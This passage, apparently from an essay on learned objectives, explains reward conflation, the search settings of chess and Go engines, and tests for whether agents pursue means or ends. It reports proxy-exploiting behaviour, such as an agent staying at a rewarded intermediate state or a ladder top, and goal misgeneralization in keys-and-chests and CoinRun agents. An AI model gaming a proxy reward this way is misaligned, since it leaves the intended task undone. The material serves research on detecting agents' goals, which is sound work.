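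The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on from there succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Success takes it to the means, where the reward is −1. From the means, the agent can stay or move on to the end, where the reward is a large number M. After the end it always returns to the common state. (Marklund and colleagues call the means the "instrumental goal" and the end the "terminal goal".)

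If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Each round averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the means instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. The table includes each state's value, counted from the common state.

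| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

Under the proxy, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the means earns 1 per step, nearly five times as much, so an agent that maximises the proxy goes to the means and stays there for ever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

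The proxy reward is still far higher at the end than at the means, and the proxy's degree of conflation is only about 0.10. With these numbers, the best policy switches from moving on to staying once β exceeds about 0.06. At that point the proxy reward at the means is about 0.2, or one per cent of the reward at the end.

Theorem 1 of the paper covers any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is optimal under a proxy with at least that much conflation earns a true average of −1. For a minimum of 0.1, the proof uses an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the worked example fails with an M of 20.

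Two features of the example cause the failure. The agent can rarely reach the high-reward state, because each visit sends it back for a long wait, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads. The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments with the same two features, but they have not proved this, and they think their exact formula for conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

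Marklund and colleagues do show how conflation can arise when a system learns from human choices. In a common method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the system is trained as if they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch leads. Someone who compares two fragments of a chess game may prefer the one that ends with an extra queen, because that game will probably be won. The system would then learn a reward for having the queen. For comparisons of single steps from the same state, Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, if the comparisons link all the states. This is complete conflation, with β equal to 1. In the example above, the learned reward for staying at the means would be 18.6 per step, counted from the common state.

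Something similar happened in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which Marklund and colleagues discuss. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The harm comes from rewarding the agent at every step for being in a valuable position. Potential-based shaping rewards it for changes in the potential, so it gains nothing by waiting. Suppose someone trained a new chess agent on AlphaZero's value estimates. If the agent received the estimate as a reward after every move, then in a position rated 0.95 it would collect 38 points by delaying checkmate for 40 moves, and only 1 point for the checkmate. If it instead received the result plus the change in the estimate, with the estimate set to zero once the game was over, its best moves would be the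 same as if it were rewarded only for the result.

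## Engines whose goal is set outside the network

Some game engines have part of their goal written into the search, where anyone can read and change it. Doing so makes the engine play for something else without altering the network. Because that part of the goal is already known, these engines show what a probe of the network can and cannot reveal about it.

### Leela's three outputs

AlphaZero and the early versions of Leela count a draw as half a win, so one number from the value head covers all three results. Leela's networks since July 2019 estimate separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. Positions with the same single score can therefore have different chances of a draw. In one drawn game between Leela and Stockfish, Stockfish rated every position from move 22 onward as exactly level, while Leela gave both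 sides good winning chances and put the probability of a draw below 50 per cent up to move 50. In another drawn game from the same match, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

The search still needs one number to compare moves. Write W, D and L for the three probabilities and d for the value of a draw. The score is then

Q = W − L + d·D

Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the list of the program's settings, calls d the draw score. With the default of 0, the formula gives ordinary chess scoring. With −1, it gives the scoring for Armageddon, a format in which Black wins if the game is drawn. The setting applies from White's perspective, so a negative d makes White avoid draws and Black seek them. A user can change it in a text file without retraining the network.

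Suppose Leela is playing White and can choose between two positions. In position A, the network gives White a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 50 per cent chance of a draw and no chance of losing. In position B, the chances are 65, 10 and 25 per cent.

| Value of a draw (d) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.30 |

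Leela chooses A with ordinary scoring and B once a draw is worth less than −0.25. The network receives the same two positions in every row, so its activations are also the same. A probe for material, king safety or even the likelihood of a draw would give the same readings whether the engine scores a draw as usual or as a loss.

The value of a draw is a setting in Leela, but AlphaZero learns it in training because its value head combines the chances of a win, draw and loss into one number. An estimate of 0.5 could mean equal chances of a win and a draw, or a 75 per cent chance of winning and a 25 per cent chance of losing. If draws were worth −0.5, the first position would fall to 0.25 and the second would stay at 0.5, but the original estimate is the same for both. Someone who wanted AlphaZero to avoid draws would have to retrain it or recover the probability of a draw from its activations.

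### Contempt and the length of the game

A second setting, contempt, makes Leela act as if it were stronger or weaker than its opponent by a chosen number of Elo points. Unlike the draw score, which changes the engine's utilities, contempt changes its beliefs. It adjusts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss before the search uses them, without changing the value of each result.

The two settings can have the same effect on play. In an invented example, contempt raises White's chances in position A to 55 per cent wins and 45 per cent draws, and in position B to 75 per cent wins, 8 per cent draws and 17 per cent losses. The scores are now 0.55 and 0.58, so Leela chooses B even though a draw is still worth 0. An observer who saw only the move could not tell which setting the user had changed.

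Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggests using contempt to find openings that suit a stronger or weaker opponent, and to play against Leela when it starts the game without some of its pieces. When Leela is missing a knight, the developers suggest a simulated advantage of 250 Elo points. In their tests, Leela still played reasonably with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poorly without a bishop. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) recommends a series in which the grandmaster Matthew Sadler used the setting to look for "crazy" ideas in the Sicilian Najdorf opening. It also announces a fix for a bug that had weakened contempt in networks that predict more draws. Before the fix, the same contempt setting could produce bolder play with one network than with another.

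A related setting affects only what Leela displays. At one end of its range, Leela shows the adjusted probabilities that the search uses, and at the other it shows an estimate of the objective evaluation. With contempt on, the displayed evaluation may therefore differ from the one used to choose the move.

The third group of settings concerns how long the game will last. Leela has had a separate output that predicts the number of moves left since 2020. If the score Q of a position is above 0.80 or below −0.80, the search can add a small bonus for a shorter win or a longer defeat. The bonus is

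m·(1.65·|Q| − 0.65·Q²)

where m depends on how many moves the engine expects to save or gain, with a cap of 0.03. (The documentation gives the default bonus per move as 0.00, presumably because of rounding, since an exact zero would switch the bonus off.) The expression in brackets rises from about 0.90 when |Q| is 0.8 to 1 when |Q| is 1, so the bonus never exceeds 0.03. That is enough for Leela to choose a quick win rated at 0.96 over a slow one rated at 0.98.

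AlphaZero had no incentive to win sooner, which is why it could throw away its queen in winning positions. Leela's developers may have had practical reasons for adding a bonus for shorter wins, but the engine's score counts a shorter win directly, whether or not it leads to anything else. If a user sets the cap on this bonus to zero, the network will predict the length of the game as before, but the prediction will no longer affect which move Leela plays.

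### What stays behind in the network

Even with these settings, part of the goal stays inside the network. The policy head was trained on searches that used ordinary scoring, so it still directs the search towards moves that were good under that scoring. Leela Chess Zero's developers point out that contempt does not affect the policy head, and advise users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions before trusting the result. In a short search, the policy head's bias towards the old scoring may outweigh the new setting.

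The draw score also achieved less than the developers had hoped. It had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. Leela performed poorly in Armageddon games because White was too unlikely to beat a strong modern engine from the starting position.

The value head's forecasts also become less reliable when the scoring of draws changes, because they describe games between players who accepted draws when they had nothing better. A player who avoids draws will take more risks, and the results will change. Suppose that this turns half of the draws in positions A and B into equal numbers of wins and losses. Position A then has 62.5 per cent wins, 25 per cent draws and 12.5 per cent losses. With draws worth −0.5, A's score rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and B's rises from 0.35 to 0.375, so the reversal disappears and the two positions are equally good. Leela would learn this only from games played under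 the new scoring. The developers did carry out one test run made up entirely of Armageddon games.

### How a finished game gets its score

AlphaZero's search scores a finished game using the rules, not the network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) contrasts this with the method of AlphaZero's successor, MuZero.

Leela Chess Zero works the same way as AlphaZero. According to its documentation, the search can evaluate a final position without sending it to the network. If an available move gives checkmate, the search can also mark the position before that move as decided. By default, it treats the second occurrence of a position as a draw, although the rules of chess require a third. Users can also connect tablebases, which are databases of the correct results for positions with few pieces.

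This matters to anyone looking for the terminal objective inside the network. An agent whose only goal is to win differs from one that also values material in how it ranks finished games. In AlphaZero and Leela, the rules and settings determine that ranking, and they give no credit for material. Reading the code is a better way to find the ranking than running the value head on a finished game. The engine never uses the head to evaluate such positions during play, and if the training data contain only positions in which a player still has a move to make, the head hasn't been trained on them either. Its estimate for a checkmate could be almost anything without affecting play.

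However, the rules decide the engine's play only when the search reaches the end of the game. Suppose someone edited AlphaZero's rules so that giving checkmate counted as a loss, without changing the network. In the opening, no simulation gets as far as checkmate, so the engine would play for an attack as usual. In the smothered mate position, the search would find that the final knight move now loses, so the engine would keep its queen. It would build up winning positions and then avoid giving checkmate. To give AlphaZero a consistent new goal, a programmer would have to change the rule and also retrain the network so that its forecasts match. Leela's draw score can be changed without retraining, since the search can apply the new value to predicted draws as well as real ones.

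MuZero does place the value of a win inside the network. It learns a model of the game and searches within that model, so no program detects the end of the game during the search. The search treats final positions like any others and always uses the network's estimate. It may even continue past checkmate into positions that cannot exist. Training therefore treats a finished game as a state that lasts for ever, so that the estimate should remain equal to the result.

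*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested whether it does. Search trees from Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, contained many of these impossible positions, which became more common near the end of a game and in larger searches. Over 500 games, the network's values stayed accurate for up to ten moves past the end of the game.

For MuZero, then, it makes sense to look inside the network for something that represents a finished and won game. If the network wrongly represented an unfinished position as a win, nothing in the search would correct it. In video games, the network also predicts the reward for each action, and the search adds these predictions to its estimate of later rewards.

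### The winning margin in Go

The score in Go is a closer parallel to material in chess. A player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White usually gets another 7.5 points for moving second. The player with more points wins, and the margin does not affect the result.

AlphaGo learned only from who won each game, and it became known for giving up points to play safe moves when it was ahead. If one move has a 97 per cent chance of winning by about 3 points, and another has a 95 per cent chance of winning by about 20, a program that counts only wins will play the first.

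*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero. Its network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each intersection. These predictions are meant to speed up learning, since the final ownership of each intersection shows which part of the board the network misjudged, while a loss shows only that something went wrong. In Wu's training runs of about two days, the full program reached an Elo rating of 1329, and a version without the score and ownership predictions reached 1139. Wu estimates that this version needed 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

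So far the score is only a means of learning to predict the winner. But KataGo's search also gives the score some weight of its own. If x is the final margin in points, positive for a win and negative for a loss, the search maximises the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, normally 19, x₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, and c sets the importance of the score. Wu started the main training run with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The arctan function flattens at both ends, so the second term stays between −c and +c. Wu included the score to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for playing handicap games.

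With c at 0.4, every win has a utility above 0.6 and every loss has a utility below −0.6, so KataGo never prefers a certain loss to a certain win. When the result is uncertain, it will accept some risk for a bigger margin. Suppose that KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a full-sized board. By the formula, a certain win by 2 points is worth 0.90, a win by 20 points 1.12 and a loss by 20 points −1.26. KataGo should therefore give up the certain win for a gamble between the two larger margins if its chance of winning is above about 91 per cent. An engine that counted only wins would never take that gamble. (In practice KataGo approximates the second term, using the average and spread of the scores that its network predicts.)

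Because x₀ changes between searches, KataGo does not rate finished games on a fixed scale. A win by 5 points is worth about 1.07 if the expected result was a level game, but only 0.83 if it was a 20-point win. Wu's formula rewards likely gains close to the expected score and gives little extra credit for large, improbable ones. It also makes the objective depend partly on the network, which supplies x₀.

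### The same prediction as a means and as an end

KataGo's predictions of score and ownership both began as aids to training, but only the score prediction enters the utility. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) reports that neither the ownership prediction nor the prediction of the opponent's next move affects KataGo's choice of moves. A researcher who probed the network would presumably find score and ownership easily, since the network is trained to predict both, but the probe would not show that the search uses score and not ownership.

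The amount of training devoted to a prediction would not show how much the engine favours the predicted outcome either. Wu chose the weights of the extra training terms by rough guesses, aiming to make each between 10 and 40 per cent as influential as the main ones. These weights control how much training emphasises a prediction, and a programmer can set them independently of the constant c, which controls how much the engine favours the outcome.

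Comparing KataGo under two search settings is cleaner than comparing it with AlphaGo, because the two engines' networks differ in many ways besides the goal. Both networks might represent the score, and AlphaGo's has a reason to do so because the score decides who wins. *gtp_example.cfg*, an example of KataGo's settings file, lists the weights in the search. In a copy from 2024, winning has a weight of 1.0, and the "static" and "dynamic" versions of the score utility have weights of 0.10 and 0.30. If a user sets both score weights to zero, KataGo will search only for wins, as AlphaGo did. The network file does not change, so a probe for the score gives the same result. The score is partly an end in itself under the original settings, but only a means to winning when its weights are zero.

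As with Leela's draw score, some of the old goal would remain. KataGo's policy head learned from searches that gave weight to points, so it would probably keep suggesting moves that gain them. A long search could overrule those suggestions more easily than a short one. A researcher might therefore find traces of a preference for points in KataGo's move probabilities. Those traces would be evidence about the searches KataGo was trained on, and the user may since have changed how much points count.

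### Agents without a separate search

The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied played without search as a bot on Lichess and reached ratings of about 2,100 in blitz and 2,300 in bullet, both fast formats. The draw score, contempt and the bonus for short wins have no effect on this play, because all three act on the search. No formula separates the chance of a draw from the value of a draw in the network's preference for one position over another. Making it avoid draws would require retraining it or altering its activations, the method Sandmann and colleagues used to make its play less cautious.

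A few lines of code would give the same network an adjustable goal again. The program could try each legal move, calculate W − L + d·D from the value head's output for the resulting position, and play the move with the highest score. The network would not change, but the player would now have an explicit value for a draw, d.

KataGo refutes the general claim that any concept a probe can find must be part of the agent's goal. It also refutes the claim that such a concept must be only a means. Both conclusions hold for agents with no separate search, because they concern what a probe's result implies, and a network that represents the score could be part of either kind of agent.

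The reassuring part of the argument does not apply to a network that chooses moves by itself. Anyone can read the program for Leela's search and confirm that it gives no credit for material in a finished game, but here there is no such program to read. Any preference the network has for material must lie in its weights, and the fact that nobody wrote one down is weak evidence that it has none. Knowing how a network was trained is also an imperfect guide, since in the forgotten puzzles Leela's policy head favored more cautious moves than the searches it had learned to imitate.

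## Tests for an agent whose objective is unknown

Researchers who can't read an agent's objective in its code can still change its situation and watch what it does. Ordinary play reveals little, because an engine that aims to win and one that aims to capture pieces will both take a free rook. A useful test changes something that affects one objective but not the other. Most evidence on such tests comes from simple agents, language models and laboratory animals, so how the tests would work on a chess network is partly guesswork.

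### Making the means useless

An agent that collects keys only to open chests should stop once there are no chests left to open. If it keeps collecting keys, it may value them for their own sake.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes that contain keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could use every key it found. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed.

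These detours reduce the agents' total discounted reward, because the agents discount later rewards. Suppose each useless key takes ten steps to fetch and γ is 0.99. Fetching seven of them first takes 70 steps, which multiplies the value of any remaining chests by 0.99⁷⁰, or about half.

More mazes like the training ones would hardly have exposed the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses this environment and sorts its mazes by whether an agent's behavior in them reveals which of two goals it has. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent whose goal includes keys as well as chests still ends up opening chests, so it behaves much like one whose goal is only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent whose goal includes keys makes long detours, while the other does not.

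Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The training mazes never contained more keys than the agents needed, so the agents never had to learn when to stop. They may want keys, or they may have a habit of picking them up that training never corrected. Either way, they pursue keys whether or not the keys are still useful.

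A language model did better on a similar test. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on a grid. Its instructions explained the key and the door. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted steps went towards the key. In a third version, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

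The fall from 100 to 17 per cent would be expected if the key was mostly a means to an end. The model may still have a weak preference for keys, since it rarely made a detour for a useless key but often took one when this required no detour. A preference for one side of the grid could also push the last figure above 50 per cent, so Arghal and colleagues ran identical grids without the key. The paths in the two versions overlapped by about 66 per cent on average, which suggests that the key did attract the model, though some of the difference may come from randomness in its choices. The model succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but with about 100 runs of each, this gap could easily be due to chance.

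Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and so may have wrongly expected the key to help. In their navigation task without keys, they found signs that the model held mistaken beliefs. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that probes recovered from the model's activations. An agent that fetches a useless key may therefore have an unusual goal or mistaken beliefs about its environment.

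These tests also need a base rate. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was seeking the coin. Similarly, an engine whose objective gave no weight to material would still capture many queens, because capturing a queen usually helps to win.

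The CoinRun agents have a policy and a separate value estimate, much like the two heads of a chess network, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two disagreed. The value estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place its value estimate rated highest. The policy seemed to favor moving right, while the value estimate seemed to favor reaching the wall, so testing one head of a chess network may not reveal anything about the other.

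To run the test on a chess network, a researcher needs positions where extra material no longer helps. Tablebases can supply endgames in which several moves keep a forced win and one of them also captures a piece. An engine that treats material only as a means has no reason to prefer the capture for the piece itself. It might still prefer it because captures usually simplify a win, so the test should include positions where the capture makes the win longer and harder. If the engine prefers captures just as strongly there, that would suggest it treats material as an end or captures out of habit. AlphaZero accidentally provided a version of this test when it needlessly let its own queen be captured, which suggests it treats material as a means.

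### Goals that outlast their reward

Retraining is another way to break the link. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. They put 108 such agents in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 possible objects, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

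They then checked whether one score per object could account for an agent's choices, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between objects in training. After the second stage, they were still drawn to features of the first object, including features the second object lacked.

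Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until they add up to a fixed level. If all features are equally easy to learn, a stage of training changes the list of values w to

w + ((1/τ − φ·w)/‖φ‖²)·φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the rewarded object and a 0 for every other feature, and 1/τ is the fixed level. The table sets that level at 4 and starts every value at zero.

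| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After both stages, the agent values red more than black, although only black crosses earned a reward in the second stage. It already valued "cross" at 2, so it learned a smaller value for "black". Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, it would pick the red one about 73 per cent of the time.

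In the real agents, some features were easier to learn than others, and shape generally mattered more than colour. The order of the stages had an effect, but a version of the model that ignored it predicted choices almost as well. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one type of network and one learning method, so other systems may behave differently.

The experiment shows that a preference can outlast the reward that produced it. It doesn't show a means turning into an end, because the red cross was the agent's whole task in the first stage. The second stage never penalized these 108 agents for an interest in red things, because no red object was present unless the new goal was red. Retraining AlphaZero's network on losing chess would be a harsher test, because training would correct estimates that still overrated extra pieces, except perhaps in positions that the new games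 seldom reach.

### Offering a trade

An agent may value something so little that the preference shows only when the agent must give up something else to get it. For example, the engine with U = z + 0.01m will give up to 0.09 of expected result to keep a queen until the end.

A researcher could give the engine a choice between two moves, one that gives up the queen for good and has an expected result of 0.50, and one that keeps the queen to the end and has an expected result of 0.45. An engine whose only objective is to win gives up the queen. The engine that also values material rates the two moves at 0.50 and 0.54, so it keeps the queen. If keeping the queen lowers the expected result to 0.40, both engines give it up.

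The researcher can vary how much the engine must give up for a piece and find the point at which its choice changes. If pieces are purely a means, that point should be zero. If they are an end, the amount should be steady for each piece. For example, if a queen is worth 0.09, a rook should be worth 0.05 and a pawn 0.01.

However, errors in the value estimates can be as large as these differences in value. An engine whose only objective is winning will also keep the queen if it mistakenly rates the second move at 0.51. Averaging reduces random errors. If the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 100 independent positions is accurate to about 0.01. But averaging doesn't remove a general tendency to overrate queens, because that tendency shifts the estimates in the same direction in every position.

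Playing the positions out can expose such a tendency. A single game's result has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the average of 10,000 games is accurate to about 0.01. If those games average 0.45 and the value head forecasts 0.51, the forecast is too high by about 0.06. The games can't show whether this is a forecasting error or a preference for queens.

The policy head is easier to test. If the value head's forecasts are accurate and the policy head still chooses moves with worse expected results to keep a queen, forecasting errors in the value head don't explain the choice. Leela's forgotten puzzles are somewhat similar, except that the policy head favored safety instead of keeping a queen, and the explanation seemed to be habit.

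Very one-sided positions offer a cleaner comparison. As a predictor of the result, an extra queen adds almost nothing once a game is nearly won, but under U = z + 0.01m it is still worth 0.09. A preference that stays the same size in level and won positions would therefore be suspicious. (AlphaZero's value head cannot output a number above 1, so it could not rate a win with an extra queen at 1.09. It would have to mark down wins without one.)

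An engine that prefers draws could appear to prefer material if keeping the queen makes a draw more likely, so the two moves should have similar chances of a draw. The engine may also expect to lose the queen later anyway, in which case keeping it for now is worth less than 0.09. It would be sensible to try the test first on KataGo, whose search gives the score a weight that users can set to zero. If the test cannot detect that known preference, a negative result for another engine means little.

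### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats that press a lever for food. A rat may press because it wants the food or because pressing has become automatic. To find out which, they reduce the food's value to the rat away from the lever, for example by making the rat ill after it eats. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food. According to the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, a rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should continue as before.

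The psychologist Anthony Dickinson wrote in 1985 that the laboratory rat fits the goal-directed account. He and his colleagues had also noticed that some lever pressing continued after the food lost its value, and they speculated that this pressing was habitual. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training.

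A cached value would explain this. Suppose a rat stores a number Q for how good pressing is, and that after each press it moves Q a tenth of the way towards the reward r:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

After long training with r = 1, Q is close to 1. If the experimenters then make the food unpleasant away from the lever, so that its reward is now −1, Q doesn't change because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. A rat that works out what pressing leads to will value pressing at −1 straight away. The experimenters withhold the food during the test because delivering it would lower Q, making it negative after seven presses. Without food, Q falls towards zero at the same rate whether or not the food has lost its value.

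The overtrained rat has an out-of-date stored estimate, which makes it look as though it values pressing levers for its own sake. The keys-and-chests agents may have something similar. So if an agent keeps pursuing a means that is no longer useful, that alone doesn't show that the means has become an end.

Letting an agent experience an outcome again may help to show whether it acts on a stored estimate or enjoys the action itself. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sugar pellets pressed a lever as much as a control group while no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned. This fits the idea that the rats acted on a stored estimate and corrected it when they encountered the pellets again. But an unpleasant enough pellet might also discourage a rat that enjoyed pressing.

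The same difficulty is worse for a value head, because training lowers an estimate that is too high whether the excess comes from an outdated forecast or from a liking for the position itself. A preference that disappears during retraining could therefore have been either one.

Animals can also fail to respond to devaluation without long practice. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, compared rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training. Only the 8-day group pressed the lever less when the food had lost its value. The insensitivity after two days can hardly be an overlearned habit, and a partly trained network might likewise fail the test because it has not yet learned which actions lead to which outcomes.

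How an animal learns its actions also matters. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, taught three- and four-year-olds two actions, each of which played clips from a different cartoon, and then showed them one of the cartoons until they tired of it. Children who had learned the actions together then preferred the one that played the other cartoon, while those who had learned them separately chose both equally. Chess networks always learn from choices between moves, which may make them more sensitive to an outcome's current value, though a comparison with preschool children is weak evidence for this.

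Devaluation also needs a control for general effects, since a full rat may do less of everything. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes one. The mice could drink either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different flavour for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned, although they had drunk similar amounts of both.

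In chess, a devaluation test would devalue winning. But if a programmer only edits AlphaZero's rules so that checkmate counts as a loss, the value head's estimates will stay the same, because it has no input that describes the rules. This result follows from the design, so it cannot show whether the network treats anything as an end.

A fair test has to include the rules in the network's input. One could train the network on ordinary chess and on a reversed game in which the checkmated player wins, with an extra input indicating which game is being played, and leave out one kind of position from the reversed game, such as rook endings. If the network adjusts its estimates correctly when first given those positions, it is using material and king safety as means to whatever now counts as winning. If it still rates a safe king highly, it has a cached value, a learned end or a failure to generalise.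 Testing a third feature that matters equally in both games would help to check for a failure to generalise.

### Offering a new means

A researcher can also leave the old means working and add a better way to reach the same end. An agent that wants the end should adopt the better way and drop the old means once it no longer contributes anything, while an agent that wants the old means for its own sake will be reluctant to switch.

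In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instructed OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". In one version, they added that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". Asked for breakfast ideas, the model hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", the model stopped pursuing that word and moved on to "banana". The added sentence had made "monkey" worth pursuing as a means to "banana".

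This is a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, because the instructions stated the goal and told the model to reason logically about it. Even a convincing result would show only that one thing is a means to another. "Banana" was presumably a means of following instructions, or part of a habit of doing so, and the test doesn't show where such a chain of means ends.

A language model can read about a new means, but a chess network cannot. Suppose a programmer adds the rule that a player also wins by moving the king to one of the four centre squares. AlphaZero's search can discover this if it tries the right moves, but the policy head has learned that walking the king into the centre is usually a terrible idea. Say it gives the first king move a probability of 0.001 and nearly all the rest to a move with an average estimate of 0.2. If the constant k in the search rule is 2 and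 an untried move starts with an average of 0, the search first tries the king move when

2 × 0.001 × √N > 0.2 + 2/√N

where N is the number of simulations so far. That takes about 12,000 simulations, compared with the 800 that AlphaZero used for each training move. With fewer, the engine would continue to play for checkmate, and an observer might wrongly conclude that checkmate mattered to it more than winning.

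The researcher should therefore start with positions where the engine can be shown to find the new win, perhaps by forcing the search to examine it. If the engine then passes up a certain win by a king move to collect pieces, that suggests it treats collecting pieces as an end in itself. If it takes the win, the result is less informative than it seems, because the program scores the new win directly and would do so whatever the network had learned.

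Without search, the network would have to learn the new rule from further games. A useful test would compare positions where the king can soon reach the centre with positions where it cannot. If the network forecasts results, material should stop affecting its output only in the first kind.

### Intention to capture a queen

Ward and colleagues also give a general definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

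The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. It requires that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as under π]

where U is the agent's utility and Y is a set of outcomes. No smaller set may be enough, which keeps side effects such as the burnt car out of Y. (The full definition also specifies the random circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.)

For example, an engine might have a choice between capturing a queen and playing a quiet move. The capture leads to a win with a final material balance of +9, and the quiet move leads to a draw with level material. The capture is worth 1 to an engine whose only objective is winning, and 1.09 to an engine with U = z + 0.01m. The table shows what the quiet move would be worth if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

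| Guaranteed outcome | Engine that counts only the result | Engine that also counts material |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The queen disappears as if captured | 1 | 1.09 |
| White wins | 1 | 1 |
| White finishes nine pawns ahead | 0 | 0.09 |
| White wins and finishes nine pawns ahead | 1 | 1.09 |

If the queen will disappear anyway, the quiet move becomes as good as the capture for both engines, so both intend to capture the queen under Ward and colleagues' definition. They want this result, because someone who intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. A researcher who finds that an engine intended the capture therefore cannot tell from this whether the capture was a means or an end.

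The guaranteed win does separate the engines. It makes the quiet move as good as the capture for the first engine, but the quiet move is still 0.09 worse for the second. The two moves are equal for the second engine only if the final material is guaranteed too, so by the definition it intends to finish ahead in material and the first engine does not. However, a researcher needs to know the utilities in the table to reach this verdict, and the test was supposed to discover those utilities.

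The same problem affects the related concept of an instrumental control incentive, which Ward and colleagues take from Everitt and others. An agent has this incentive over an outcome if controlling that outcome, separately from the other effects of its action, would matter to the agent. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. The capture of the queen lies on such a path for both engines because it helps to win. Final material lies on one only if the diagram has an arrow from final material to utility, and whoever draws the diagram has to decide whether to include that arrow.

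Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition that does not require the utility function. A researcher makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to the CoinRun agents. When a coin appeared right in front of an agent trained with coins only at the end of the level, the agent ran on as before, so it had not intended to get the coin. They note that a strict test would also check larger sets of outcomes, which is infeasible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the opposite result after more varied training: agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins wherever they were.

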